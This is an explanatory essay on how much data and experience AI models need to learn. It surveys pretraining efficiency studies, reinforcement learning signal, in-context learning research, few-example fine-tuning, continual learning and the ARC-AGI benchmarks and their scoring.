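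Kim and colleagues, in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), asked how much a model could learn from a fixed amount of text if computation were unlimited. They used 200 million tokens, Patel's estimate of what a person takes in by adulthood. Making the model larger and repeating the text more often eventually made it worse, because it began to memorise. They prevented this with a penalty on large weights about 30 times stronger than usual. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Extrapolating to unlimited computation, they estimated that the combined method would need 5.17 times less data than the standard one.

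Kim and colleagues made the result more practical by training a single model, an eighth of the collection's size, to imitate the collection. It kept 83 per cent of the benefit of averaging. In a separate test, they continued training an existing model on mathematical text, and ordinary training would have needed 17.5 times as much data to match their methods. That larger figure is for a model that had already been trained on a great deal of text.

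Another approach is to have a model write more training text. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), Yang and colleagues searched a training set for pairs of documents on related subjects and trained a model to write one document when given the other. They used this model to produce new documents and mixed them in with the originals. With models of 3 and 6 billion weights and up to a trillion tokens of training, this worked better than repeating the original text, and gave up to about 60 per cent of the improvement expected from 20 times as much real text. The generator learned only from the same training set, although an outside model helped find the pairs.

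Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained their models on patterns generated by cellular automata, which are grids whose cells change from step to step according to a rule about their neighbours. Each sequence followed a different random rule, so a model could predict the next step only by working out the rule from the earlier steps. After about 160 million tokens of this data, which contained no language, the models learned ordinary text, mathematics and code 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than models trained from scratch. Their final perplexity, a measure of how uncertain they are about the next token, was up to 6 per cent lower. Training first on the patterns also worked better than training first on ten times as much web text.

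That saving is small but interesting, because it covered both data and computation. It also resembles what evolution may have done for people. The patterns taught the network to look for rules in a sequence but taught it no facts about the world. Most of the benefit vanished when the researchers reset the part of the network that relates earlier tokens to later ones.

The BabyLM contest, which limits training data to 100 million words, has produced the most striking results. On the contest's own combined tests, which concentrate on grammar and basic understanding, the best entries in 2023, its first year, outscored models trained on trillions of words. The 2024 winner combined two training methods, predicting the next word and filling in missing ones. These entries show that a model can learn a great deal of grammar from about as many words as a 12-year-old has heard, but not that it can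 learn what a 12-year-old knows. No entry comes close to holding a useful conversation about biology. In 2024, no entry that learned from images as well as text beat the organisers' baseline models, which fits poorly with the theory that children need fewer words because they can see.

Leaving out the contest, whose tests are too narrow to measure overall savings, these experiments suggest that training can use between 1.4 and about 17 times less data. Some of the savings overlap. Kim and colleagues' factor of five already includes repetition and larger models, so we can't multiply it by Muennighoff's 16 or Patel's ten. If the cellular automata added their full benefit to that factor of five, the total saving for training from scratch would be about eightfold. The gap between models and people in the data they need to learn language is probably at least a factor of several hundred.

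Few people tried to reduce the data needed to train language models while new text was easy to find. Now that companies have a stronger reason to try, data efficiency might improve quickly at first, as it did in Atari games, though most methods so far save data by using more computation.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

In pretraining, a model learns from every token, but reinforcement learning gives it much less to learn from. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model attempts a task many times and a checker scores each attempt. Training then makes the above-average attempts more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

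If the checker only marks an attempt right or wrong, the result carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt was. The average is

bits per rollout = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the model's chance of success. At even odds a rollout is worth a full bit. At a 1 per cent chance it is worth 0.08 bits, and at one in a thousand about 0.01. A rollout might run to 10,000 tokens, and the same length of ordinary text, at the 4 bits per token assumed earlier, would carry about 40,000 bits. Most of those 40,000 concern trivial matters of wording, while the single bit is about whether the solution works, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in useful information. The difference is still very large.

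Hard tasks waste the most attempts. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a batch of a thousand has only a 63 per cent chance of containing a success. When every attempt fails, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of using computation to find good data, and points out that it works only if the model already has some chance of finding the solution. In his view, this is why companies buy so many worked examples from experts. An example that raises the chance of success from one in a thousand to one in ten cuts the attempts needed per success from a thousand to ten.

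As with AlphaZero, the model's sample efficiency depends on whether the hundreds or thousands of rollouts per task count as samples. If a student does a textbook problem twice and a model does it a thousand times, each has used one problem, but the model has made 500 times as many attempts. A company with a reliable automatic checker will care about the number of problems, because people have to write those, while the attempts require only computation. The number of attempts also matters for understanding what sort of learner the model is.

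Reinforcement learning on language models also leaves out most of what made EfficientZero efficient at Atari, especially the world model it used for planning. Language models mostly learn from actual attempts. Developers have had little reason to change this in mathematics and programming, where running the real checker usually takes fewer resources than predicting its result. They would have a much stronger reason in fields where each attempt takes months or needs a human judge.

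Faster computers make other parts of training cheaper, but not the expert examples. The experts complete tasks, write marking schemes and explain their reasoning step by step. Epoch AI reports that Surge, one of the suppliers, has had more than a billion dollars in revenue, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning.

### Did better data drive the progress?

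Patel doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in the last few years. He thinks models improved mainly because companies gave them more and better data. He points out that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can collect a leading model's answers through its public service and train on them, but they can't copy its training tricks that way. If the tricks mattered most, he reasons, catching up would take longer.

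This better explains how followers catch up than how leaders get ahead. A better model's answers make good training data regardless of why the model is better. Competitors can also read published papers and hire each other's staff.

For the years up to 2023, the evidence is against a simple version of Patel's view. Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in language modelling to larger models and larger training sets together. They attribute 57 per cent of the gain between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3 to model size, 36 per cent to more data, and about 6 per cent to better data or better use of it.

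His view fits the later period better. Epoch AI thinks most of the recent gains in software may come from better data, as developers replaced raw web pages with carefully filtered and often machine-written text. It also notes that capabilities had risen over the previous year without much growth in training computation. Training on another model's output can have a large effect. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the model it learned from with 3 per cent of the computation, though the original model still had to be trained first. But Epoch AI isn't sure that better data explains most of the gains, because some studies tried to exclude models trained on other models' output and still found very fast progress.

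Kaplan's statement that algorithmic progress dominated may not contradict Patel, since people often use "algorithmic progress" for everything except computation, including better data. OpenAI's loss figures are harder to reconcile with Patel's view. The sharp improvement in pretraining loss since February 2026 can't have come from practising expert-written tasks in reinforcement learning, because pretraining loss doesn't depend on that stage. Better pretraining text or a better way of learning could explain the improvement.

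Patel is probably right that purchased data accounts for much of what recent models can do in particular professions. His doubt about sample efficiency is harder to assess, because better data and better learning both lower the loss. A company could separate the two effects fairly cheaply by training one small model with its 2022 methods and another with its current methods, on the same hundred billion tokens, and publishing both results.

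## Learning from a few examples after training

However much text a language model needs for pretraining, it can often learn a new task afterward from a few examples in a prompt. This in-context learning was part of what changed Hinton's mind, and it complicates any simple claim that AI learns slowly.

### How a model follows an invented rule

Suppose someone makes up an arithmetic operation and types this prompt:

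```
3 ◊ 4 → 14
5 ◊ 1 → 12
2 ◊ 6 → 16
7 ◊ 2 →
```

The rule is to add the two numbers and double the result, so the answer is 18. The model has to work out that the lines are examples of the same rule, that an answer follows the arrow, and that the diamond stands for an operation. Then it has to find the operation. The second line rules out "multiply the numbers and add 2", which fits the first line but would give 7 on the second.

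The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which changes as it passes through dozens of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the list at one position take in information from the lists at earlier positions. By the last layer, the list at the final arrow contains information from all three examples, and the model converts it into a probability for every possible next token. If the model has found the rule, it gives 18 most of the probability.

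The weights don't change. They determine how information moves between positions, and they would be the same for any other rule. Only the lists of numbers carry this particular rule, so the model keeps nothing of it once the software discards them. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) gives the fixed weights as one reason in-context learning surprised researchers. Another is that the ability wasn't apparent in smaller models.

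Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, moved a rule from one prompt to another. They gave models examples of simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, with an arrow between each input and its answer. They copied the list of numbers that one of the middle layers produced at the final arrow and pasted it into the same position in a prompt with no examples. The model usually still did the task. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes similar task vectors that appear after fine-tuning and reports that their usefulness depends on the pretraining data.

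### Two explanations of fast learning

One explanation is that the model recognises a task it already knows. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, point out that a model can't predict a document well without working out what kind of document it is. Short biographies, for instance, tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. If a prompt says that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then begins a sentence about Marie Curie, GPT-3 finds "Polish" the likeliest next word. Xie and colleagues' formula for this, written as a sum over the tasks the model knows from pretraining, is:

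p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

Each example shifts probability towards the tasks that make it likely. If the right task makes every example twice as likely as a rival does, ten examples favour it by about 1,000 to 1. A few examples are enough because the model only has to choose among tasks it has already learned.

To test this, Xie and colleagues generated artificial text from a small set of hidden sources, each with its own rules about which token tends to follow which. Every training document came from a single source. Both transformers and LSTMs trained on this text could learn from examples in a prompt, and they did better with more examples and with longer ones. Models trained on text without the hidden sources lacked this ability. Larger models were better at it than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, which the theory doesn't explain.

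The other explanation is that pretraining builds a learning algorithm into the network, and that the algorithm runs whenever the model reads a prompt. The best-studied candidate is gradient descent, the standard method of training networks, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Take a very simple model that multiplies its input by a weight, and start the weight at zero. After one step of gradient descent on N examples, its prediction for a new input x is:

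prediction = (step size / N) × Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

Each example's answer yᵢ counts in proportion to how well its input xᵢ matches the new one. Suppose the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and the new input is 3. The weighted sum is 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30. Half of that is 15, and multiplying by a step size of 0.4 gives the right answer, 6. With the same inputs, that step size works for any multiplier, so the examples 1 → 5 and 2 → 10 would give a prediction of 15.

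An attention layer can compute this sum without changing any weights, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) show in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They trained a single simplified attention layer on freshly generated problems of this kind, usually with ten examples each. Its error matched that of one step of gradient descent, even on inputs of a different size from those in training. Its weights nearly matched those they had worked out by hand. Networks with more layers learned to outperform plain gradient descent.

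Von Oswald and colleagues expect this to explain only a limited part of what happens in full-sized models. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022) applied the idea to existing GPT models and real language tasks. One difficulty is that the order of the examples doesn't affect the sum above, but it can affect a language model's answers.

Both explanations are probably right, in different circumstances. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*, trained transformers on varying numbers of simple numerical tasks. With few training tasks, the models treated every new problem as one they had already seen. Past a certain number, they began to solve new tasks. So a model that learns slowly during training can learn quickly afterwards if its training is varied enough that a general method predicts better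 than a list of memorised tasks.

### From GPT-3 to a whole grammar book

Before 2020, the usual way to teach a language model a task was to fine-tune it on thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI then built GPT-3, which was about ten times larger than any earlier language model. In a press statement about the work, Amodei, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, wrote that few-shot learning had "emerged" from it. (Dario Amodei now runs Anthropic.)

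OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-3 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. With 32 examples per task in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 71.8. BERT-Large, a 2018 model, scored 69.0 after fine-tuning on about 125,000 examples in total, roughly 500 times as many as GPT-3 had in its prompts. People score 89.8, and the best fine-tuned model at the time scored 89.0. GPT-3 did no better than chance on one task, deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

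The researchers also gave GPT-3 definitions of invented words and asked it to use each one in a sentence. After a few demonstrations with other invented words, it could generally use a new one correctly from a single definition. The task is very close to Marcus's "schmister" test from two years earlier.

As prompts grew longer, people could fit in more examples. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds or thousands of examples at a time, and its performance kept improving on many tasks. One task was to track whether the number of 1s so far in a string of digits was odd or even. With 8,192 examples in the prompt, Gemini did better than a smaller network trained from scratch on 20 times as many.

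One of the few direct comparisons with a person involves Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in western New Guinea and almost no text on the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) gave models material from a field linguist's grammar, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. One person learned from the same materials. On a scale of 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a reference translation, the person scored 57.0 and the best model 45.8 when translating into Kalamang. When translating from Kalamang, the person scored 51.6 and the best model 44.7. The following year, Google put the whole book into Gemini 1.5 Pro's prompt and reported that the model translated into Kalamang about as well as the person.

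Gemini may have made little use of the grammar book's explanations. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) separated the book's explanations from its example sentences and found that almost all the benefit came from the examples. A model can therefore apply the definition of one new word and still get very little from 500 pages of grammatical description.

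### Training on a thousand examples, or one

Fine-tuning now also needs surprisingly few examples. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on 817 mathematics problems with carefully chosen solutions. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did much the same with 1,000 problems, using solutions written by a Gemini model. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training a small Qwen model on a single problem.

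| Task | Examples | Before | After | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, *LIMO* | 817 | 16.5% | 57.1% | about a third |
| AIME 2024, *s1* | 1,000 | 26.7% | 56.7% | about a third |
| MATH-500, one-example training | 1 | 36.0% | 73.6% | 40 to 90% |

AIME is an American competition for strong school students, and the human figure is for a typical entrant. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems from a larger collection, on which a computer science student scored about 40 per cent and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90 per cent. These people didn't learn from the same examples as the models, so their scores show how hard the tests are, not how fast people learn. The 2024 AIME had only 30 questions, and the two starting scores for the same Qwen model differ by about three questions.

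Training *s1* on all 59,000 problems its researchers had collected, rather than the 1,000 they selected, helped it answer only one more AIME question correctly when the method of answering was the same. This supports the suspicion that companies buy more expert examples than they need, at least in subjects that the model's earlier training covered extensively.

The single-example result is less surprising than it looks, partly because the model attempted its one problem over a million times, with around a thousand attempts in each of more than a thousand training steps. Much of the gain also came from learning to format answers so the grader could read them. Without that, the improvement on MATH-500 was 8.6 percentage points instead of 37.6.

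*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes it even harder to see this as learning mathematics. Rewarding a larger Qwen model at random raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards did little or nothing for Llama and OLMo models. Since these rewards contain no information about mathematics, they must have brought out habits that Qwen already had from pretraining, such as writing its reasoning as computer code.

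Fine-tuning on a few examples can thus bring out an ability when pretraining has already supplied most of it. None of these experiments shows how many examples it would take to teach a skill that pretraining hadn't covered.

### Whether models learn or only recognise

The same doubt applies to examples in prompts. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels on such examples with random ones, so a glowing film review, for instance, might be labelled "negative". Across 12 models, including GPT-3, accuracy typically fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. The models evidently used the examples to identify what kind of text to expect and which labels were available, and could already distinguish a good review from a bad one.

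The finding doesn't carry over to tasks like the diamond operation, where a model can't know the rule beforehand and couldn't learn it from random answers. So it doesn't show that in-context learning is just a way of telling a model which of its skills to use. The finding also depends on the model. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed every label instead of randomising them. Small models kept giving the usual answers, while large ones increasingly followed the reversed labels.

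Large models could also learn from labels with no relation to the task, such as "foo" and "bar". *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports that sufficiently large models can separate points into two groups from numerical examples alone. Agarwal and colleagues found that Gemini, too, tended to stick to its prior associations after a few examples with reversed labels but overcame them after many. So large models do learn from the examples, although they still rely heavily on prior knowledge.

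In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t* (2025), Han and McClelland taught people and language models the same made-up facts, which ranked five famous Americans, including Einstein and Elvis Presley, by chess ability. Learners saw only statements about neighbours in the ranking, always in one order, and had to say whether each was true. They then answered questions about every pair in both orders. Someone who had learned that Lincoln was better than Presley should also know that Presley was worse than Lincoln, and should be able to chain several such facts together.

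Han and McClelland recruited 72 people and used three open models from 2023 and 2024, each with about 70 billion weights. They tested the models after fine-tuning and, separately, with all the earlier statements and answers in the prompt.

| Learner | Repetitions to pass 90% on the taught statements | Ratio to people |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the statements in the prompt | 2 | 0.2 |
| People | 10 | 1 |
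| Fine-tuned models | 35 | 3.5 |

The fine-tuned models eventually learned every statement perfectly, yet they did no better than guessing when a question reversed the order of the names. Their overall accuracy was 79 per cent when the ranking put Einstein above Presley and 73 per cent when it put Presley above Einstein. People scored 90 and 86 per cent. Models given the statements in the prompt did better than the fine-tuned ones but still worse than people, especially on questions that required chaining facts when the ranking put Presley above Einstein.

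The most successful people had turned the separate statements into one ranked list without being told to. They scored about ten percentage points higher than the others and answered faster. Llama 3.1 hadn't made such a list for itself, but it answered almost perfectly when Han and McClelland put one into the prompt.

The experiment favours people in two ways. Han and McClelland excluded the 18 people who hadn't learned the statements well enough, and no model failed that test. They also used models from before the current generation, and a newer reasoning model would probably write out the ranking unprompted. The failure of fine-tuning may be harder to fix by making models more capable, because fine-tuning adjusts a model to the text without having it work out what follows.

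### Learning from unfamiliar documents

Real work seldom comes as a list of examples. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could learn from long, unfamiliar documents. Experts wrote or adapted 500 of them, including the laws of a fictional country, the manual for a drone delivery system and the rules of new games. They also wrote 1,899 tasks that depend on the material. In a check without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1 per cent.

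When given the documents, ten leading models solved an average of 17.2 per cent of the tasks, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent. Models did worst on tasks where they had to find a pattern in experimental data or reason about a simulated environment, solving 11.8 per cent on average.

These scores look terrible partly because the marking is so strict. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion (Epoch AI, *CL-bench*), and each task has about 17. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* that GPT-5.1 met 76 per cent of the criteria but fully solved only 22.6 per cent of the tasks. Even a learner who met 95 per cent of the criteria would solve only about 43 per cent of the tasks if its mistakes fell at random. A human score on the same tasks would make the results much easier to interpret. The experts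 spent about 20 hours on each document and its tasks, so an outsider might struggle too.

When GPT-5.1 missed just one criterion, it had usually overlooked a local rule rather than a fact. One document, for example, required the exact label "Sequence_Gap_Warning" whenever an event number was missing from a log. A model that spotted the gap but left out the label failed. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.1 list such rules before answering, then check its draft against the list and fix it. This raised its score to 28.1 per cent. The lists covered 94 per cent of the rules the graders checked, so the model could find the rules when told to, but it often didn't look for them otherwise.

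Newer models have made only modest progress. *Learning to Learn from Context* (AllSpark Team, 2026) tested several in September, and the best were Hy4-preview at 27.6 per cent and Kimi K3 at 27.0. The comparison included none of the leading closed models.

The team also showed that models can get better at learning from documents with practice. They took 3,515 public documents, changed the names and numbers so that a model couldn't answer from memory, and generated about 10,000 questions with answers from a stronger model. Fine-tuning on these raised a small Qwen model's score from 13.7 to 22.8 per cent, and reinforcement learning raised it to 24.6. The fine-tuning also raised the model's score from 47.4 to 63.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. The reinforcement learning then undid most of that gain.

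A companion test, CL-bench Life, uses chats, activity logs and other personal records. *Ask Before You Answer* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who pastes in fifty chess games and mentions not being comfortable with chess notation. Two messages later, the user asks which moves would have been better. All four models in the study, including OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, replied in chess notation. On average, the models solved 14.6 per cent of the tasks, or 21.0 per cent when told to first write down what the user wanted and what to look for.

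### What remains when the session ends

A model that has learned Kalamang from a book in its prompt needs the book again in the next conversation, whereas a person who has learned it from a book still knows some of it the next day. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, compares the model's forgetting to "long-term memory loss".

Patel's complaint about working with models was largely about this kind of learning. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes him as saying that a model helping to draft an essay would give bad suggestions for the first few paragraphs, then start to give good ones once he had rewritten them. In the next session, its suggestions would be bad again. Even within a long session, a coding assistant that had condensed its history to save space would sometimes undo an improvement that had taken a lot of work, because the summary left out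 the reason for it.

Mowshowitz replies that people could solve much of this by keeping better notes. Patel could save his corrections and put them at the start of every session, and a programmer could explain an improvement in a comment beside the code. A prompt can hold hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the model can look up far more. Users can also return a model to exactly the same state and try again, which a teacher can't do with a student.

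This reply has some experimental support. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* gives systems six sequences of related tasks, 301 in all, and measures whether experience on earlier tasks helps with later ones. The top two of its twelve systems, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, simply keep the history in the prompt. Inside Claude Code, a more elaborate harness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained as much from experience but scored slightly lower overall and cost more to run.

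Models can also continue to improve over a long session. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) gave them 12 hours on each of 134 tasks and fitted a curve to the average results:

score after t hours = ceiling / (1 + (midpoint / t)^β)

The midpoint is the time needed to reach half the ceiling, and β controls how sharply the score rises around it. For Claude Opus 4.8, the ceiling was 55 per cent, the midpoint 0.8 hours and β 0.93. These values give scores of about 30 per cent after one hour and 51 per cent after twelve. Some of the rise must come from having more time and more attempts, so the curve doesn't measure only learning.

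Even long prompts eventually fill up, and *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) notes that earlier tasks in a prompt inevitably influence a model's predictions on later ones. *Context Language Models* (2026) therefore lets the model edit its own prompt by keeping some parts and cutting others. This worked better with a more capable model. On one set of computer tasks, a model with 27 billion weights edited its prompt an average of 2.6 times per task, while one with 9 billion averaged 1.4 edits and made none in half the tasks.

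Notes also work best for things people can put into words. A firm's refund policy fits easily into a prompt, but most of the judgement an experienced editor has built up over ten years doesn't, and Patel's saxophone comparison was about skills of this kind. Mowshowitz answers that, with enough work, he could write a program to make a robot play the saxophone. He concedes that a language model couldn't do this alone, and says this is why the field is moving towards models that use tools. The robot would then play the tune without the model learning anything by practice, which would be good enough for many employers.

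The alternative is to store what a model learns in its weights. This frees up the prompt, but training on new material tends to damage old skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains that learning in the prompt avoids this risk, but the material has to fit within a limited length. Han and McClelland's results suggest that a fine-tuned model may remember a statement without being able to use it flexibly.

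Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) found a partial remedy in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. They trained a model on a passage, then asked it questions about the passage without including it in the prompt. Training on the passage alone raised accuracy only from 32.7 to 33.5 per cent. Accuracy rose to 47.0 per cent when they also trained the model on implications of the passage that it had written out itself, and used reinforcement learning to improve what it wrote. Han and McClelland's best learners did something similar when they turned loose facts into a ranking. But the model gradually forgot earlier passages as it trained on new ones.

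Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks forgetting is "totally curable". In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast about their new company, Oak Lab, he says all learning is continual and shouldn't need a separate term. He puts his hopes in the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a method that keeps resetting a few of a network's least useful units while it trains. The method's best-known test, published in 2024, showed that the resets prevented a different problem, in which ordinary networks slowly lose the ability to learn new tasks. Preserving that ability doesn't necessarily stop a network from forgetting what it has already learned.

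*Nested Learning* (2025) tries to remove the sharp distinction between a model's prompt and its weights. It treats in-context learning as one case of a model adapting to its current input, and proposes networks in which some parts change quickly and others slowly. A cruder approach is to keep fine-tuning a model on its recent work. In the scenario *AI 2027*, companies do this every week and later every day. Greenblatt thinks a simple version, with fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning, would already have fixed Patel's podcast problems, and that nobody had packaged it as an easy product.

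### Which claims about slow learning survive

In 2018, Marcus could reasonably claim that neural networks can't learn a new task from a few examples or a new word from its definition. By the middle of 2020, in-context learning in GPT-3 had shown the claim to be false. A forecast based on the fine-tuning practice of 2019 would have overestimated the number of examples needed to teach a model a new language task by a factor of hundreds, because in-context learning became an alternative to fine-tuning within a year.

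Hinton's version of the comparison, between a pretrained model and an educated adult, holds up fairly well for short text tasks. In Han and McClelland's experiment, models with the statements in the prompt needed a fifth as many repetitions as people did, but the models were worse at drawing conclusions from what they had learned. Lake and colleagues had the same complaint, that people get something richer from each example. Results on CL-bench suggest that current models still miss a good deal of what a careful reader would learn from a long document.

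The results on learning from a few examples, from GPT-3 onwards, do not contradict the claim that producing a capable language model takes far more data than raising a capable person, because that claim is about training from scratch.

Patel's claim that models don't learn on the job has weakened but has not been refuted. Long prompts and good notes already provide much of what he wanted for knowledge that a worker could write down. A model can retain skills that come only from practice if its weights are changed, but the published methods for changing them still erase some of its earlier knowledge.

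## Learning unfamiliar environments by acting

A learner given a prompt full of examples or documents doesn't have to find things out by trial and error. The AI researcher François Chollet has built a series of tests based on his definition of intelligence. The newest one gives no instructions and counts every action the test-taker takes.

### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much experience it has had and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to the tasks. By this definition, if two programs start with the same knowledge and play the same hundred rounds of an unfamiliar card game, the one that then plays better is more intelligent.

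On this view, skill alone proves little, because a developer can produce much of it with built-in knowledge or extra training. AlphaZero's strength at chess has to be weighed against its 44 million practice games. The definition turns the critics' complaint about data into something researchers can try to measure, but a fair test must control for both priors and experience, which is difficult.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that our broad everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. If that doubt is right, a system could pass Chollet's tests and still lack much of what people mean by intelligence.

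### Puzzles with a few examples

The first test, ARC-AGI-1, appeared with the 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be to fill every enclosed space with yellow. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

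The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that answered without reasoning first still did badly as they got larger. In 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5 per cent with test-time training, fine-tuning a model on each puzzle's examples before it answers. That December, OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, also did very well.

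ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules and take people about five minutes each. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams scored 24 per cent in 2025. The results page of ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, shows that by November 2026 GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5 per cent on the first test and 95.8 per cent on the second.

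The foundation says people can solve every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, but that doesn't mean a typical person can. As *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out, on average fewer than five of the nine or ten people who tried each puzzle solved it, so the average score was 53 per cent or lower. GPT-5.2 had already passed that level.

The foundation also suspects that models had trained on similar puzzles. A company can have a model generate millions of them, check its answers automatically and train on the correct ones. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids of numbers without naming the test or explaining the colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those numbers.

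Some of these puzzles, though, can be solved without pretraining. ARC Prize reports that CompressARC, a program that trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve, solves roughly 20 to 34 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 and about 4 per cent of ARC-AGI-2.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a screen of 64 by 64 coloured squares and at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo button and a click on any square. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, which object they control or how to win. The game waits for each action, so fast reflexes give no advantage.

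Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers left out letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". A player can still expect objects to hold together, collide or fall, but can't guess that a key opens a door, a guess most people made in Dubey and colleagues' game.

The designers also checked for games that were too similar, meaning that one program could win both and was no more than half as long as two separate winning programs combined. The 25 public games have 183 levels, according to *Schema* (2026). Another 55 games are semi-private, for testing commercial models, and 55 are fully private, for the foundation's competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways.

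To find out how well people play the games, the foundation tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game without having seen it before. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

### How the score works

The score compares an agent's actions with people's, one level at a time:

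level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Here a is the number of actions the agent took, and h is the median number among the people who finished that level. With an even number of finishers, h is the higher of the two middle values. An unfinished level scores zero. Only actions sent to the game count, so reasoning and running code do not add to a.

Suppose the median person took 20 actions.

| Agent's actions | Level score |
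|---|---|
| 100 | 4% |
| 40 | 25% |
| 25 | 64% |
| 20 | 100% |
| 18 or fewer | 115% |

Squaring the ratio makes wasted actions expensive. The foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human median, since finishing the level after that would earn less than 4 per cent. (The formula in the foundation's paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level to score 132 per cent. The paper's text gives 115 per cent as the maximum, and *VISTA* (2026) gives the official scorer's formula with the cap applied after squaring.)

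Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the levels have weights of 1 to 6, for a total of 21. An agent that matches the median on the first five levels but fails the last scores 15/21, or 71 per cent. An agent can make up for a slow level by playing other levels in the game faster than people do, but it can't make up for an unfinished one. The final score is the average over all the games, so it can't exceed 100 per cent.

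The foundation changed the scoring soon after launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the original baseline was the second-best of the ten players. No level could score above 100 per cent. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced a move to the median because one lucky player could set the old baseline. The cap was also raised, so one poor level no longer spoils the score of an otherwise excellent game.

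The LessWrong user momom2 argues in *momom2's Shortform* that even the median guarantees people a high score. The foundation drops games that too few people can finish, then takes the median of only those who finished. Squaring further lowers any score below that level, and the cap hides most of what lies above it. This is a fair objection to the launch slogan that humans score 100 per cent and AI less than 1. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. But the objection also implies that a high machine score is more impressive, because the machine has to match people who were good enough to finish.

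### From under 1 per cent to 100

At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also scored below 1 per cent, citing the foundation's study of 160 games played by the two models. An agent that finished every level just inside the action limit would have scored about 4 per cent, so these models were mostly failing to finish levels.

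Scores then rose quickly. The table combines the foundation's published results with those *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported after the foundation's December announcement. The two harnesses differ in what information they let a model retain.

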